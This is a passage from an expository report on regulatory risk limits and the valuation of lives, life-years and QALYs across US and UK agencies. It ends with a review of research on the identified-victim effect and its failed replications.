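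The automatic train controls that Congress ordered are a more convincing example of failure. They cost about $120 million per death prevented or its equivalent, which is above the top of Broughel and Viscusi's range after adjusting for inflation, and discounting cannot explain the high cost.

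## The yearly risk of death that different regimes accept

Many regulators directly limit individual risk, which is a person's chance of dying from a particular hazard. A train passenger can't work out this risk from the cost per death prevented, such as the $120 million for automatic train controls. The regulators' limits are hard to compare because they use different units. American rules on carcinogens usually state the risk over a lifetime, British safety guidance per year, and rocket rules per launch.

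### Converting the limits to one unit

If a person faces the same small risk r every year for T years, her total risk R is:

R = 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ ≈ r × T

Dividing a lifetime limit by the number of years therefore gives the yearly risk:

- 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life is about 22 in a million a year.
- 1 in 10,000 over a 70-year life is about 1.4 in a million a year.
- 1 in a million over a 70-year life is about 0.014 in a million a year.

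These figures are averages, since cancer tends to appear long after exposure. They also overstate the risk of death somewhat, because the limits generally count cancer cases, and some patients survive.

Most of the American limits in the table come from *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995), which collected the numbers in federal and state rules on chemicals and radiation. The British limits come from HSE's 2001 framework, and the rocket limit comes from *Safety criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations, as of August 2026. The road figure is a very rough estimate from *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay that a former ExxonMobil engineer wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

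| Hazard | Limit as written | Yearly risk per million people | What the number does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation, US nuclear plant workers | Dose of 5 rem a year | 2,500 | Ceiling |
| All work, British workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1,000 | Ceiling |
| Radon in US homes | 1 in 100 per lifetime | 140 | Advice to householders |
| Industrial hazards, British public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 | Ceiling |
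| US roads | None | About 100 | Observed average |
| Radiation from nuclear plants, US public | Dose of 0.1 rem a year | 50 | Ceiling |
| Carcinogens in US workplaces | 1 in 1,000 per working life | 22 | Benchmark for a risk worth regulating |
| New housing near British hazardous plants | 10 in a million a year | 10 | HSE advises against building above it |
| US hazardous air pollutants and contaminated sites | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1.4 | Ceiling |
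| US rocket launches, public | 1 in a million per launch | 1 for each launch | Ceiling |
| Any hazard, Britain | 1 in a million a year | 1 | Risk usually low enough to leave alone |
| Animal-drug residues in US meat | 1 in a million per lifetime | 0.014 | Risk that counts as zero |

The highest figure is about 175,000 times the lowest. The ratio would be infinite if the table included carcinogenic food additives, for which American law allows no risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to apply its 1 in a million standard to colour additives in the 1980s, but a court ruled that Congress had intended to allow zero risk.

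### What agencies did in 132 decisions

Agencies don't always act on their published numbers. In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) inferred risk tolerances from 132 federal decisions on carcinogens for which officials had a risk estimate in advance. They compared whether the agency had acted to reduce the risk with the lifetime risk to the most exposed person and the expected number of cancers.

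Agencies always acted on risks above one level and never acted on risks below another. Both levels were lower when more people were exposed to the risk. The figures in brackets are yearly risks per million people, averaged over 70 years.

| People exposed | Agencies always acted above | Agencies never acted below |
|---|---|---|
| A small group | 4 in 1,000 (57) | 1 in 10,000 (1.4) |
| The whole US population | 3 in 10,000 (4.3) | 1 in a million (0.014) |

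Between the two levels, agencies regulated a chemical if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, and did not if it cost more.

The size of the exposed group mattered when EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. EPA conceded that the "relatively high risk" to the most exposed people might have justified a rule, but it expected less than one cancer death a year in total. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 in a town of 10,000 people means one cancer in 70 years. The tolerance for the whole population, 1 in a million, is a hundred times stricter per person but allows 230 cancers over the same period among the 230 million Americans of the time.

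Travis and colleagues called the consistency among agencies surprising. The pattern resembles HSE's framework, which sets both a ceiling on risk and a level too low to worry about. It may also explain some of the spread in Morrall's table of costs per life saved. If agencies reduced the highest individual risks whatever the cost, they would sometimes spend very large sums to protect small groups of heavily exposed people, such as the workers OSHA's arsenic rule covered.

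The evidence for these thresholds is limited. The $2 million figure is based on 23 chemicals, and the researchers set the thresholds after seeing the decisions, without testing them on later ones. Nearly all of those decisions come from the Reagan administration. Before 1980, agencies generally treated 1 in a million as the negligible level of risk, whatever the size of the population. Every decision to leave a small group facing a higher risk came after 1983, so the risk tolerated for small groups may have risen a hundredfold within a few years.

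Sadowitz and Graham came to nearly the opposite conclusion eight years later. They found that lifetime risks anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million had some regulatory importance, and they saw no "coherent or uniform process" behind the numbers. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one looked at actions and the later one at written standards. The ends of the written range are also unusual. The 1 in 100 is EPA's nonbinding advice on radon, and the 1 in 100 million is a 1973 FDA proposal that the agency later relaxed.

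Sadowitz and Graham found inconsistencies that are hard to explain. Under a single waste law, EPA classified waste as hazardous if chemicals leaching from it posed a lifetime risk above 1 in 100,000, but took waste off the hazardous list only if the risk was below 1 in a million. In its guidance on rivers and lakes, EPA preferred a risk of 1 in a million, but it approved dioxin standards in Maryland and Virginia that allowed more than ten times that.

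### Cautious estimates and counted deaths

The road figure is based on actual deaths, while most of the chemical figures are forecasts that are probably too high. For the sweetener saccharin, the FDA estimated 1,200 cancer deaths a year but said the true number could be anywhere from zero to that figure, which is a yearly risk of between zero and about 5 in a million. Open University teaching material likewise says that the real risk behind a one-in-a-million estimate is probably much lower and may be zero. A 1991 critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, claimed that the methods behind such estimates may overstate the expected risk by several orders of magnitude.

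A risk limit therefore means little without the method used to estimate the risk. When the FDA relaxed its cancer risk limit for drug residues in meat from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, it also adopted a more cautious model of how that risk depends on dose. The stated limit rose a hundredfold, but the amount of residue allowed may have changed much less.

Many limits also apply to the most exposed person, who may be hypothetical. HSE sets its controls for a "hypothetical person", such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site. Suppose a factory exposes ten neighbours to a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 and another 99,990 people to a risk of 1 in a million. The average risk is then about 1 in a million, a hundredth of the ten neighbours' risk. An analyst who multiplied the highest risk by the whole population would expect ten cancers instead of about 0.1. Nearly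 a third of the population estimates that Travis and colleagues used were calculated this way.

### Ceilings, goals and units of exposure

A ceiling can be far above the actual risk. HSE says that its limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, when the ceiling for British workers was 1,000 deaths per million a year, the actual rate was 77 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 47 in construction and under 3 in services. Gas accidents killed fewer than one person per million a year. Occasionally the actual risk is higher than the limit. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to MIRI's essay, but about 1% of crewed launches have failed.

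In the United States, EPA tends to set ambitious radiation limits and then grant exemptions, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets looser limits and requires plants to do better wherever practical. In a 1993 statement issued with EPA, the NRC put the difference between the agencies' acceptable lifetime risks at about tenfold but described the practical effect of their approaches as "largely the same".

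EPA's rules on hazardous air pollutants first require factories to install the best controls achievable. EPA then decides whether the remaining risk calls for more. It sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on anyone's lifetime risk, regardless of cost, and tries to meet a goal of bringing as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost into account. Comparing EPA's goal with another agency's ceiling would therefore show a hundredfold gap even if the two agencies had the same ceiling. EPA does not always rely on the risk test. It proposed a second review of residual risk for plants that make polyether polyols, which are ingredients of plastic foams, but in the final rule it set its limits on ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, under a provision for updating control technology.

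The yearly risk allowed by a per-launch or per-hour limit depends on how often a person is exposed. A neighbour who faced the maximum permitted risk at each of 50 rocket launches a year would have a yearly risk of 50 in a million, the same as the NRC's ceiling for the public. For airliners, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft. Under that limit, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year has a yearly risk of at most 0.1 in a million from one such failure, and a pilot who flies 900 hours has at most 0.9 in a million.

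How strict a limit is also depends on how many hazards it covers. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the limit of 1 in a million per launch applied to each hazard separately. The current rule applies the same number to debris, toxic gas and blast together, so it can be up to three times as strict. For spent nuclear fuel disposal, EPA chose a limit equivalent to a lifetime risk of 5 in 10,000, or about 7 in a million a year. EPA acknowledged that this looked lax beside its air and waste rules, but pointed out that those rules cover exposure by a single route, while the fuel limit covers the dose to the whole body.

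Some of the limits cover more than deaths. The rocket limit counts casualties, which include serious injuries, and HSE's advice on housing is based on the chance of receiving "a dangerous dose, or worse".

### When the size of the crowd sets the limit

Regulators can also limit the total harm, which may constrain an operator far more than the individual limit. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a rocket launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 1 in 10,000. If 100 people are in danger, each can face the full individual limit of 1 in a million. If a million people are in danger, their average risk can be at most 1 in 10 billion, 10,000 times lower.

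The same rule can therefore allow very different individual risks from a launch over empty country and a launch near a city. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since the rule treats expected casualties equally in both places. But quoting only the individual limit would greatly overstate the danger that the rule permits near a city.

### How far the spread shrinks

Comparing only limits of the same kind removes most of the 175,000-fold spread. Among ceilings that protect the public from imposed risks, HSE's is 100 in a million a year, the NRC's is 50 and EPA's for air pollutants is 1.4, so the highest is about 70 times the lowest. Among levels that regulators treat as too small to matter, HSE's 1 in a million a year is also about 70 times the FDA's figure for meat.

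The factor is 70 in both cases because British and American officials chose the same numbers, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but HSE applied them to a year and the American regulators to a 70-year life. The gap is smaller still where HSE's criteria affect real decisions. Its threshold for advising against new housing near a hazardous plant is only seven times EPA's ceiling for air pollutants.

HSE's risk ceiling for workers is 45 times OSHA's benchmark for carcinogens, but the death rate in British construction was only about twice that benchmark. Even the second comparison is rough, because OSHA's figure is a cautious estimate of the cancer risk from one substance and the British rate counts fatal accidents of every kind.

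Americans' average risk of dying in a car crash is about 70 times the ceiling for air pollutants. That ceiling applies to a cautious estimate of the risk to the most exposed person. If the estimate is ten times too high, the gap is about 700-fold, and it is wider still for people who live further from the factory. Part of the gap arises because the road figure covers all of a person's driving, while the pollution limit covers one kind of source. Officials also chose the pollution limit, whereas nobody adopted the road death rate as a target.

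## Lives or years of life: age adjustments and health care thresholds

The limits and costs compared so far treat every death alike, whether the person loses fifty years of life or six months. Many economists instead count years of life, or years weighted by health. Health services usually count this way, and they pay far less for a year of life than safety regulators' VSLs imply. American regulators have twice varied the value of a prevented death by age, for older people in 2003 and for children in 2024, and abandoned the change both times.

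### From a life to a year of life

The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) puts money on one expected year of life. Analysts usually derive it from a VSL by dividing by the discounted number of years that a typical person in the VSL studies can still expect to live:

VSLY = VSL ÷ Σ sₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

Here sₜ is the chance of still being alive in t years and r is the discount rate. For HHS, Kearsley uses an age of 40, the average in the studies behind the department's VSL. A 40-year-old can expect to live another 40.7 years, or 23.1 years after discounting at 3%. Dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per life-year.

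A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. In an example from the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options* (2025), a policy that gives two people an extra year each at 50% quality of life is worth one QALY. To derive a value per QALY from a VSL, analysts also multiply each future year by a weight qₜ for average health at that age:

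value per QALY = VSL ÷ Σ sₜqₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

The 40-year-old's 40.7 remaining years amount to 33.6 QALYs, or 19.5 after discounting at 3%. HHS divides the same $14.1 million by fewer QALYs than life years, so its value per QALY, about $726,000, is higher than its VSLY.

The discount rate affects these values about as much as the uncertainty in the VSL does. At a 3% rate, HHS's low and high VSLs give $285,000 and $930,000 per life-year. The central VSL gives about $346,000 with no discounting and $1,030,000 at 7%, because a higher rate gives distant years less weight and near years then account for more of the VSL. Six extra months for a patient who is ill today would be worth $173,000 with no discounting and $515,000 at 7%.

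### Three policies in three units

Suppose a government can afford only one of three equally expensive policies. A crash barrier would prevent one expected death, of a 30-year-old with 50 years left to live. A heatwave programme would prevent two expected deaths, of 75-year-olds with 12 years left each. A drug would give 60 very ill patients another six months each. The table uses a 3% discount rate and assumed health weights of 0.9 for the 30-year-old, 0.75 for the 75-year-olds and 0.4 for the patients.

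| Policy | Deaths prevented | Life-years | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash barrier | 1 | 25.7 | **23.2** |
| Heatwave programme | **2** | 19.9 | 14.9 |
| Drug | 0 | **30.0** | 12.0 |

The heatwave programme prevents the most deaths, the drug adds the most life-years and the barrier adds the most QALYs. Without discounting, the barrier would also add the most life-years, at 50.

The table lists no prevented deaths for the drug because its patients soon die of the same disease. But everyone dies eventually, so preventing a death always means postponing it, and the definition of a VSL doesn't specify how long the delay must be. An analyst who counted each of the 60 postponed deaths as a prevented death would value the drug at $846 million, compared with about $18 million using HHS's VSLY.

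### What people pay at different ages

Multiplying a constant VSLY by the years a person has left implies that the VSL is highest at birth and falls with age. Wage studies do not find this pattern among workers. Aldy and Viscusi (2008), as reported in a Federal Register notice (2024), found that the VSL rises until age 39 and then declines. A likely reason is that young workers have many years left but little money, while incomes and spending grow until middle age. Older workers have fewer years left but often more savings to spend on them, so it isn't obvious how fast the VSL should fall.

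Aldy and Viscusi's results do not cover children or anyone over 62, which leaves out the ages at which most people die. Surveys can include retired people but have the problems with small probabilities described earlier.

Viscusi has since estimated the VSLY directly from labour market data. *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum 2026) reproduces the main results. Using death rates by industry and occupation, Viscusi finds values of $600,000 to $800,000 per life-year at a 3% discount rate. Death rates adjusted for age give somewhat lower values. The direct estimates are higher than those he gets in the usual way, by estimating a VSL and dividing it. HHS's $611,000 is near the bottom of his range.

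Viscusi also finds that the discount rate has a "pivotal effect". The VSLY more than doubles at a rate of 10% and is much lower with no discounting. He says that leaving out discounting greatly understates the VSLY, which is right if workers care less about distant years than near ones. In that case, the rate at which workers discount future years matters as much to the estimate as anything the wage data show about risk.

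### The "senior death discount"

In 2003 EPA analysed the Clear Skies initiative, President George W. Bush's plan to reduce air pollution. As a check on its main estimate, the agency recalculated the benefits with a lower VSL for people over 70 (Kniesner and Viscusi say over 65). According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA valued preventing an older person's death at $2.3 million and a younger person's at $3.7 million. This reduced the plan's estimated benefits by more than $13 billion a year.

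Supporters of the adjustment argued that older people have fewer years to lose. Critics called it a "senior death discount", and after complaints from interest groups and members of Congress, EPA's administrator announced that the agency would stop using it. John Graham, by then the head of OIRA, advised other agencies to do the same. In its appropriations for fiscal year 2004, Congress then barred spending on analyses that used age-adjustment factors.

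OMB's Circular A-4, issued that September, told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age because the evidence on how age affects it was still uncertain. EPA's science advisers had already concluded that the research did not support most such adjustments.

Yet the same circular recommended that agencies consider also reporting life-years, which can reduce the value of preventing an older person's death by more than EPA's adjustment did. At HHS's current VSLY, preventing the death of a 75-year-old with 12 years left is worth about $6.1 million. That is 57% below the standard VSL, while EPA's discount was 37%.

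To limit this effect, the circular told agencies to use a larger VSLY for "senior citizens", since they face greater health risks and may have savings to spend on safety. It did not specify how much larger, or at what age people become senior citizens. The Congressional Research Service shows that even doubling the VSLY might not be enough. At $400,000 a year, a person over 65 with 15 years left has an effective VSL of $6 million, while a younger person with 40 years left has one of $8 million at $200,000 a year. An agency could raise the older person's VSLY until the two totals matched, but it would then be using a single VSL again.

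There is also a moral argument for counting years. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favours the young can benefit each person while they are young. A 30-year-old who dies also loses the chance to be 75. The argument is attractive for a policy that lasts for generations, but today's 75-year-olds lose out if no such rule protected them when they were young. It also does not show that older people would pay less for their own safety, which is what a lower VSL means.

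### Double the value for a child

Twenty-one years later, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods such as window blinds and chests of drawers, voted three to two to adopt HHS's VSL for adults, then $13.0 million, and to double it to $26.0 million for children. A rule that cost $200 million and prevented ten children's deaths would now pass a cost-benefit test that it would have failed at the old value.

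The commission argued in the Federal Register that using a single VSL systematically underestimates the benefits of protecting children. It relied on reviews by the consultancy Industrial Economics (2018) and by Robinson and colleagues (2019), which found five suitable publications. In those studies, people valued reducing a child's risk between 1.2 and 2.9 times as highly as an adult's, with a midpoint of about 2. The commission also cited existing protections for children, such as safety caps on medicines, and laws that require the commission to give children priority.

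The Consumer Federation of America and other consumer groups had asked for a value of a statistical life for children at least twice that for adults (Consumer Federation of America (2023)). In a statement on the CPSC's website, Commissioner Richard Trumka called the change a model for every government agency (CPSC (2024)).

The commission considered using life-years instead. A newborn can expect 78.7 more years, and an American adult of average age (48) can expect 33.5. Discounted at 2%, these become 39.7 and 24.2 years, so a constant VSLY would make preventing a newborn's death worth about 1.6 times as much as preventing the adult's. The premium would shrink gradually as the child grew up. The commission rejected this method partly because it requires a constant VSLY, which the wage evidence contradicts. The method also requires a forecast of deaths at each age, and for some products the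 commission might have had data on only a handful of past deaths.

The two commissioners who voted against the change, Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Joint Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, called it economically questionable and legally risky. By February 2026 Feldman was acting chairman, and the commission withdrew the guidance. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives four main reasons:

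- No other federal agency valued children's deaths differently, and a presidential order of 2025 had brought the CPSC under OMB's guidance.
- The evidence came from only four surveys, half of them outside the United States. They concerned deaths from illness, while the CPSC deals with dangerous products.
- The value would halve on a person's 18th birthday, although nothing suggests that willingness to pay does, and the guidance did not clearly define a child.
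- Courts might strike down rules that depended on the higher value. In 2023 a federal appeals court had ruled against the commission's window-blind standard and criticised arithmetic mistakes in its analysis.

The notice adds that a flat multiplier looks like a way to inflate benefits to justify rules the agency already wants. In its press release, the CPSC wrongly accused the previous leadership of "double-counting the lives of children"; giving a benefit more weight isn't counting it twice. The notice also describes the doubling as a sensitivity analysis, although the 2024 guidance put it in the main estimate.

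The objection about evidence is reasonable, and Robinson herself had told the commission that the ratio was uncertain. She favoured showing separate values for children at least in sensitivity analysis, as the CPSC had already done for window blinds and furniture. But the surveys do not support equal values either, since all their ratios were above one, though the difference in the Milan survey was not statistically significant. The withdrawal notice cites a median American VSL of about $7 million from studies of jobs, products and housing, but those studies mostly reflect adults' choices and provide little evidence about children.

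A better objection is that the two values are based on different people's willingness to pay. The surveys asked parents what they would pay to protect their children, because children have no money and may not understand the risk. The adult VSL leaves out what people's spouses, parents or children would pay to protect them. Some of the premium for children may therefore come from counting a family's concern for children but not for adults.

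### What health services pay for a QALY

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. For more than twenty years, NICE normally considered a medicine good value if it cost at most £20,000–£30,000 more than existing care for each QALY gained. In December 2025 NICE confirmed an increase to £25,000–£35,000, which took effect in April 2026 (NICE 2026).

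The new range applies to technology appraisals, which cover medicines and some other health technologies, but not yet to NICE's other guidance. NICE will not automatically reconsider medicines it has already rejected. It expects the change to increase the number of medicines it approves each year by three to five, from about 70 now. For ultra-rare diseases it still uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

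These figures can seem low when applied to one patient. At £35,000 per QALY, six more months in full health justify spending £17,500, and six months at a weight of 0.5 justify £8,750. Arab News reported in *AstraZeneca-Daiichi breast cancer drug cleared for NHS use in England* that NICE had approved the cancer drug Enhertu after previously rejecting it on cost. In trials, the drug extended some patients' lives by about six months. The companies credited changes in how NICE values late-stage cancer medicines and did not disclose the agreed price.

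The British government uses a higher figure when it analyses its own policies. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, told Parliament in March 2025 that the Treasury's guidance valued a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices (Livermore (2025), in *Cost Benefit Analysis*). According to the Regulatory Policy Committee, the health department used that value to estimate that raising the legal age for buying tobacco would produce £417 million in health benefits. The government would therefore spend at least twice as much to gain a QALY by preventing smoking as NICE's standard range allows for gaining one by treating lung cancer.

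The United States has no official threshold for medical care. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private research group that assesses drug prices, has based its benchmarks on $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 also forbids Medicare from negotiating drug prices using evidence that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. HHS, which oversees Medicare, can still use its $726,000 value per QALY to analyse regulations.

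The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate implied by the prices in the Enhertu report, and does not adjust for inflation.

| Use | Value per QALY | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| NICE, most medicines | £25,000 to £35,000 | $34,000 to $47,000 |
| UK Treasury, public policy | £70,000 (2020–21 prices) | $94,000 |
| Private US drug assessments | $100,000 to $150,000 | $100,000 to $150,000 |
| NICE, ultra-rare diseases | £100,000 to £300,000 | $134,000 to $402,000 |
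| HHS, regulation | $726,000 | $726,000 |

HHS's value per QALY is about 15 to 22 times the values in NICE's standard range. NICE's upper figure would give HHS's 40-year-old, who has 19.5 discounted QALYs remaining, a VSL of only about $0.9 million. The Harvard collection shows a gap in the same direction, with the median medical measure costing far less per life-year than the median control on toxic substances.

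### How much a fixed budget explains

The usual explanation is that a VSL measures willingness to pay, while a health service with a fixed budget has to consider which other treatments it must give up to fund a new one. If the NHS can gain a QALY elsewhere for £13,000, spending £35,000 on a medicine that adds one QALY means losing about 2.7 QALYs among other patients. Funding the medicine therefore reduces patients' total health, even if every taxpayer would value a QALY at £70,000.

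Published estimates put the NHS's cost of gaining one more QALY at around £13,000, well below even NICE's old range. NICE accepts that recommending a treatment displaces care elsewhere in the health service. If its threshold reflected only that displaced health, it would have fallen rather than risen. NICE's stated reasons for the increase include better outcomes for patients and support for the life sciences industry. The increase came alongside a deal with the United States to remove tariffs on medicines, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point*.

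The drug industry argued for a larger increase. ABPI, its British trade body, calculates in *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* that the old upper limit would have reached £56,794 if it had kept up with inflation since 1999. This shows how far the threshold fell in real terms, but the 1999 figure may already have been too high for the NHS's budget. ABPI later estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the new range (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That estimate leaves out the patients who lose other care because the NHS spends the money on these medicines.

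The budget can explain why NICE's range differs from the Treasury's £70,000 by a factor of 2 to 2.8, but not why HHS's value is nearly eight times the Treasury's, because the HHS and Treasury values are both supposed to measure willingness to pay. Higher American incomes account for a factor of only about 1.3 if the VSL rises in proportion to income, and inflation since 2020–21 accounts for a little more. Most of the remainder must come from differences in evidence and methods. The British value comes from surveys, while the HHS value relies largely on wage studies. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and recommends using them only where robust evidence from actual choices is missing.

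Researchers could remove differences of this kind by asking the same people about all three quantities. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* proposes using gains in life expectancy to estimate a VSL, a VSLY and a value per QALY that are consistent with one another for each person. This would not change the part of the gap caused by the budget, but it would show how much of the rest comes from comparing different surveys and markets.

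A budget limit explains the American figures less easily. Medicare, unlike the NHS, does not have a single fixed sum to divide among treatments, yet HHS's value per QALY is about five to seven times the private benchmarks for drugs.

The NHS's fixed budget is itself a government decision. At £13,000 per QALY, an extra £1 million for the NHS would gain about 77 QALYs, which are worth £5.4 million at the Treasury's own value. A government that believed both figures would have a strong reason to give the NHS more money. It might still refuse because taxes have costs of their own or because other public services could use the money even better. Until it makes that case, the budget explains why NICE has to be strict but does not resolve the inconsistency between health care and other policies.

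### The objection from disability

Counting QALYs can make extending a disabled person's life look less worthwhile than extending the life of someone without a disability. Suppose a drug gives two patients ten more years of life each. One has a permanent disability and a health weight of 0.6, and the other has a weight of 0.9. Without discounting, the first gains 6 QALYs and the second gains 9. At £35,000 per QALY, the drug is worth £210,000 for the first patient and £315,000 for the second, although both may want the ten years equally.

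The argument that old people have already been young does not apply here, because a person with a lifelong disability never receives the higher weight. The weights are also open to dispute. The Regulatory Policy Committee notes that they often come from surveys or models instead of the patient's own preferences, and people who have never had a condition may think it is worse than people who live with it do.

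Changing the survey method can change which medicines look worthwhile. NICE recently replaced a health questionnaire that offered three answers to each question with one that offers five. Writing for the drug industry's trade body, Lamb (2026) warns in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives without prolonging them.

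Defenders of QALYs reply that the weights also give credit for treating disability. If a treatment raises the first patient's weight from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years, it gains 3 QALYs, worth £105,000. If every year of life counted as 1 whatever the patient's health, the same treatment would gain nothing and a health service would have no reason to fund it. They add that NICE compares treatments and does not rank individual patients, and that it can pay more when a disease is especially severe or affects groups with poor access to good health.

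This is a good reason to keep quality weights for treatments that improve health, but not for treatments that prolong life. An analyst can count every added year at the same weight for all patients and use individual weights only for improvements in health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review already reports a measure of this kind alongside QALYs. With a common weight of 0.9, the drug gains 9 units for each patient and the treatment for disability still gains 3. However, the measure no longer distinguishes between a drug that gives ten years in good health and one that gives ten years in severe pain, and patients choosing between the two would care about that difference.

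## Identified people and statistical lives

Many writers on risk believe that societies spend far more to save people they can identify than to save an equal number they can't, a pattern psychologists call the identified-victim effect. For example, when NICE turns down a drug, some of the patients who needed it can give their names to a newspaper, but nobody can say who will die because a road agency turned down a crash barrier.

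Thomas Schelling (1968) gave the classic example in *The life you save may be your own*. A six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers flood the post office with small change. Without a new sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and slightly more people will die, but hardly anyone donates. The operation extends the girl's life only briefly, so the contrast is even sharper in life-years than in lives.

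### Four differences that usually come together

The girl differs from the future hospital patients in at least four ways. We know who she is, and she will almost certainly die without help. She is also the entire group at risk, so saving her saves everyone in it. Finally, the public has a vivid picture of her.

Any of these differences can occur without the others. If a shop sells ten poisoned yogurts to some of its 1,000 customers, ten people will die without treatment, but nobody knows which ten. If 25 people die every year at one road junction, rebuilding it could save all of its future victims, though nobody knows yet who they would be. A patient whose operation carries a 2% risk of death is identified but will probably live. It matters which difference people respond to, because few would defend letting press coverage decide who gets help, while a danger concentrated on a few people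 might justify giving them some priority.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, made the first systematic attempt to separate the effect's causes. They gave 86 people, mostly students, pairs of hazards that differed in one respect and asked how important it was to deal with each hazard. Other questions separated the two hazards in each pair.

| First hazard and second hazard | Rated the first higher | Rated the second higher | Rated both the same |
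|---|---|---|---|
| Crash victim with a short description; anonymous victim | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Ten certain deaths; ten deaths on average | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Saving 25 of 25 people; saving 25 of 50,000 | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Finding a person after poisoning; finding the person before it | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Most people rated the two hazards in a pair equally, except when the hazards differed in the share of the group affected. Another 41 people saw each pair side by side. Among them, the preference for preventing certain deaths nearly disappeared, with 11 choosing to prevent the certain deaths and eight the uncertain ones. But 21 still preferred to save 25 of 25 people, and only three preferred to save 25 of 50,000. People apparently endorse the preference for saving a larger share of a group when they notice it.

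In a second study, at Pittsburgh's airport, Jenni and Loewenstein asked people to imagine running a hospital. Some imagined refusing to pay for a treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a poisoned child. Others imagined refusing to pay for a screening programme in a community with a 0.1% chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal dose. In both scenarios, a child then died. People felt more responsible for the patient than for the child in the community, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. As in the first study, describing a victim made no clear difference, and people said they cared least about victims whose photographs they saw.

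Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the share of the group saved might explain the whole effect, but their evidence for this is limited. In the airport study, preventing two deaths out of four at a junction scored only 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale than preventing two out of 1,700 across the state, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also concede that a programme that ends all deaths at one junction may sound more effective than one that saves "exactly 25" of 50,000.

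Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, isolated a different cause, whether the victim has already been chosen. In their laboratory game, students received $10 each and half lost it by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who the number belonged to. Students gave an average of $3.42 when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they hadn't.

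Small and Loewenstein then paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each for an unrelated survey and asked them to give some of it to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. Everyone read a letter with the same descriptions of four needy families. One version said the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and the other said it would choose later. Donors gave $2.93 on average in the first case and $2.33 in the second. Vividness and the share of the group cannot explain the difference, because both were the same in both letters.

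### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Later research mostly used photographs and personal stories. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007) that a picture of a poor girl in Mali raised more money than statistics about hunger. Teaching people about this inconsistency made them give less to the girl and no more to the people described by statistics. Kogut and Ritov found in *The "identified victim" effect* (2005) that identifying sick children raised contributions mainly for a single child, not for a group of eight.

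Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size in the Habitat experiment would have been about 23 cents, compared with the 60 cents that Small and Loewenstein observed. Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as a request for money with a photograph of one poor child who bears little blame for her situation.

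Even 0.05 may be too high. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for publication bias and got 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this method can pull estimates towards zero twice, first through its starting assumptions about the size of an effect and again by averaging in a model with no effect at all. The objection is a good reason not to rely on the corrected figure alone, but new experiments have had similar results:

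- Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2007 experiment of Small and colleagues and found no effect. Identification explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in their results.
- Other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 1,835 Americans. Those who saw one named child offered about as much as those who read of an unnamed child or a group of eight.
- Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 participants. A girl's picture, name and story made people feel more but didn't make them pledge more. In one study, a letter from bereaved parents led to lower pledges than a description of a hospital's work.

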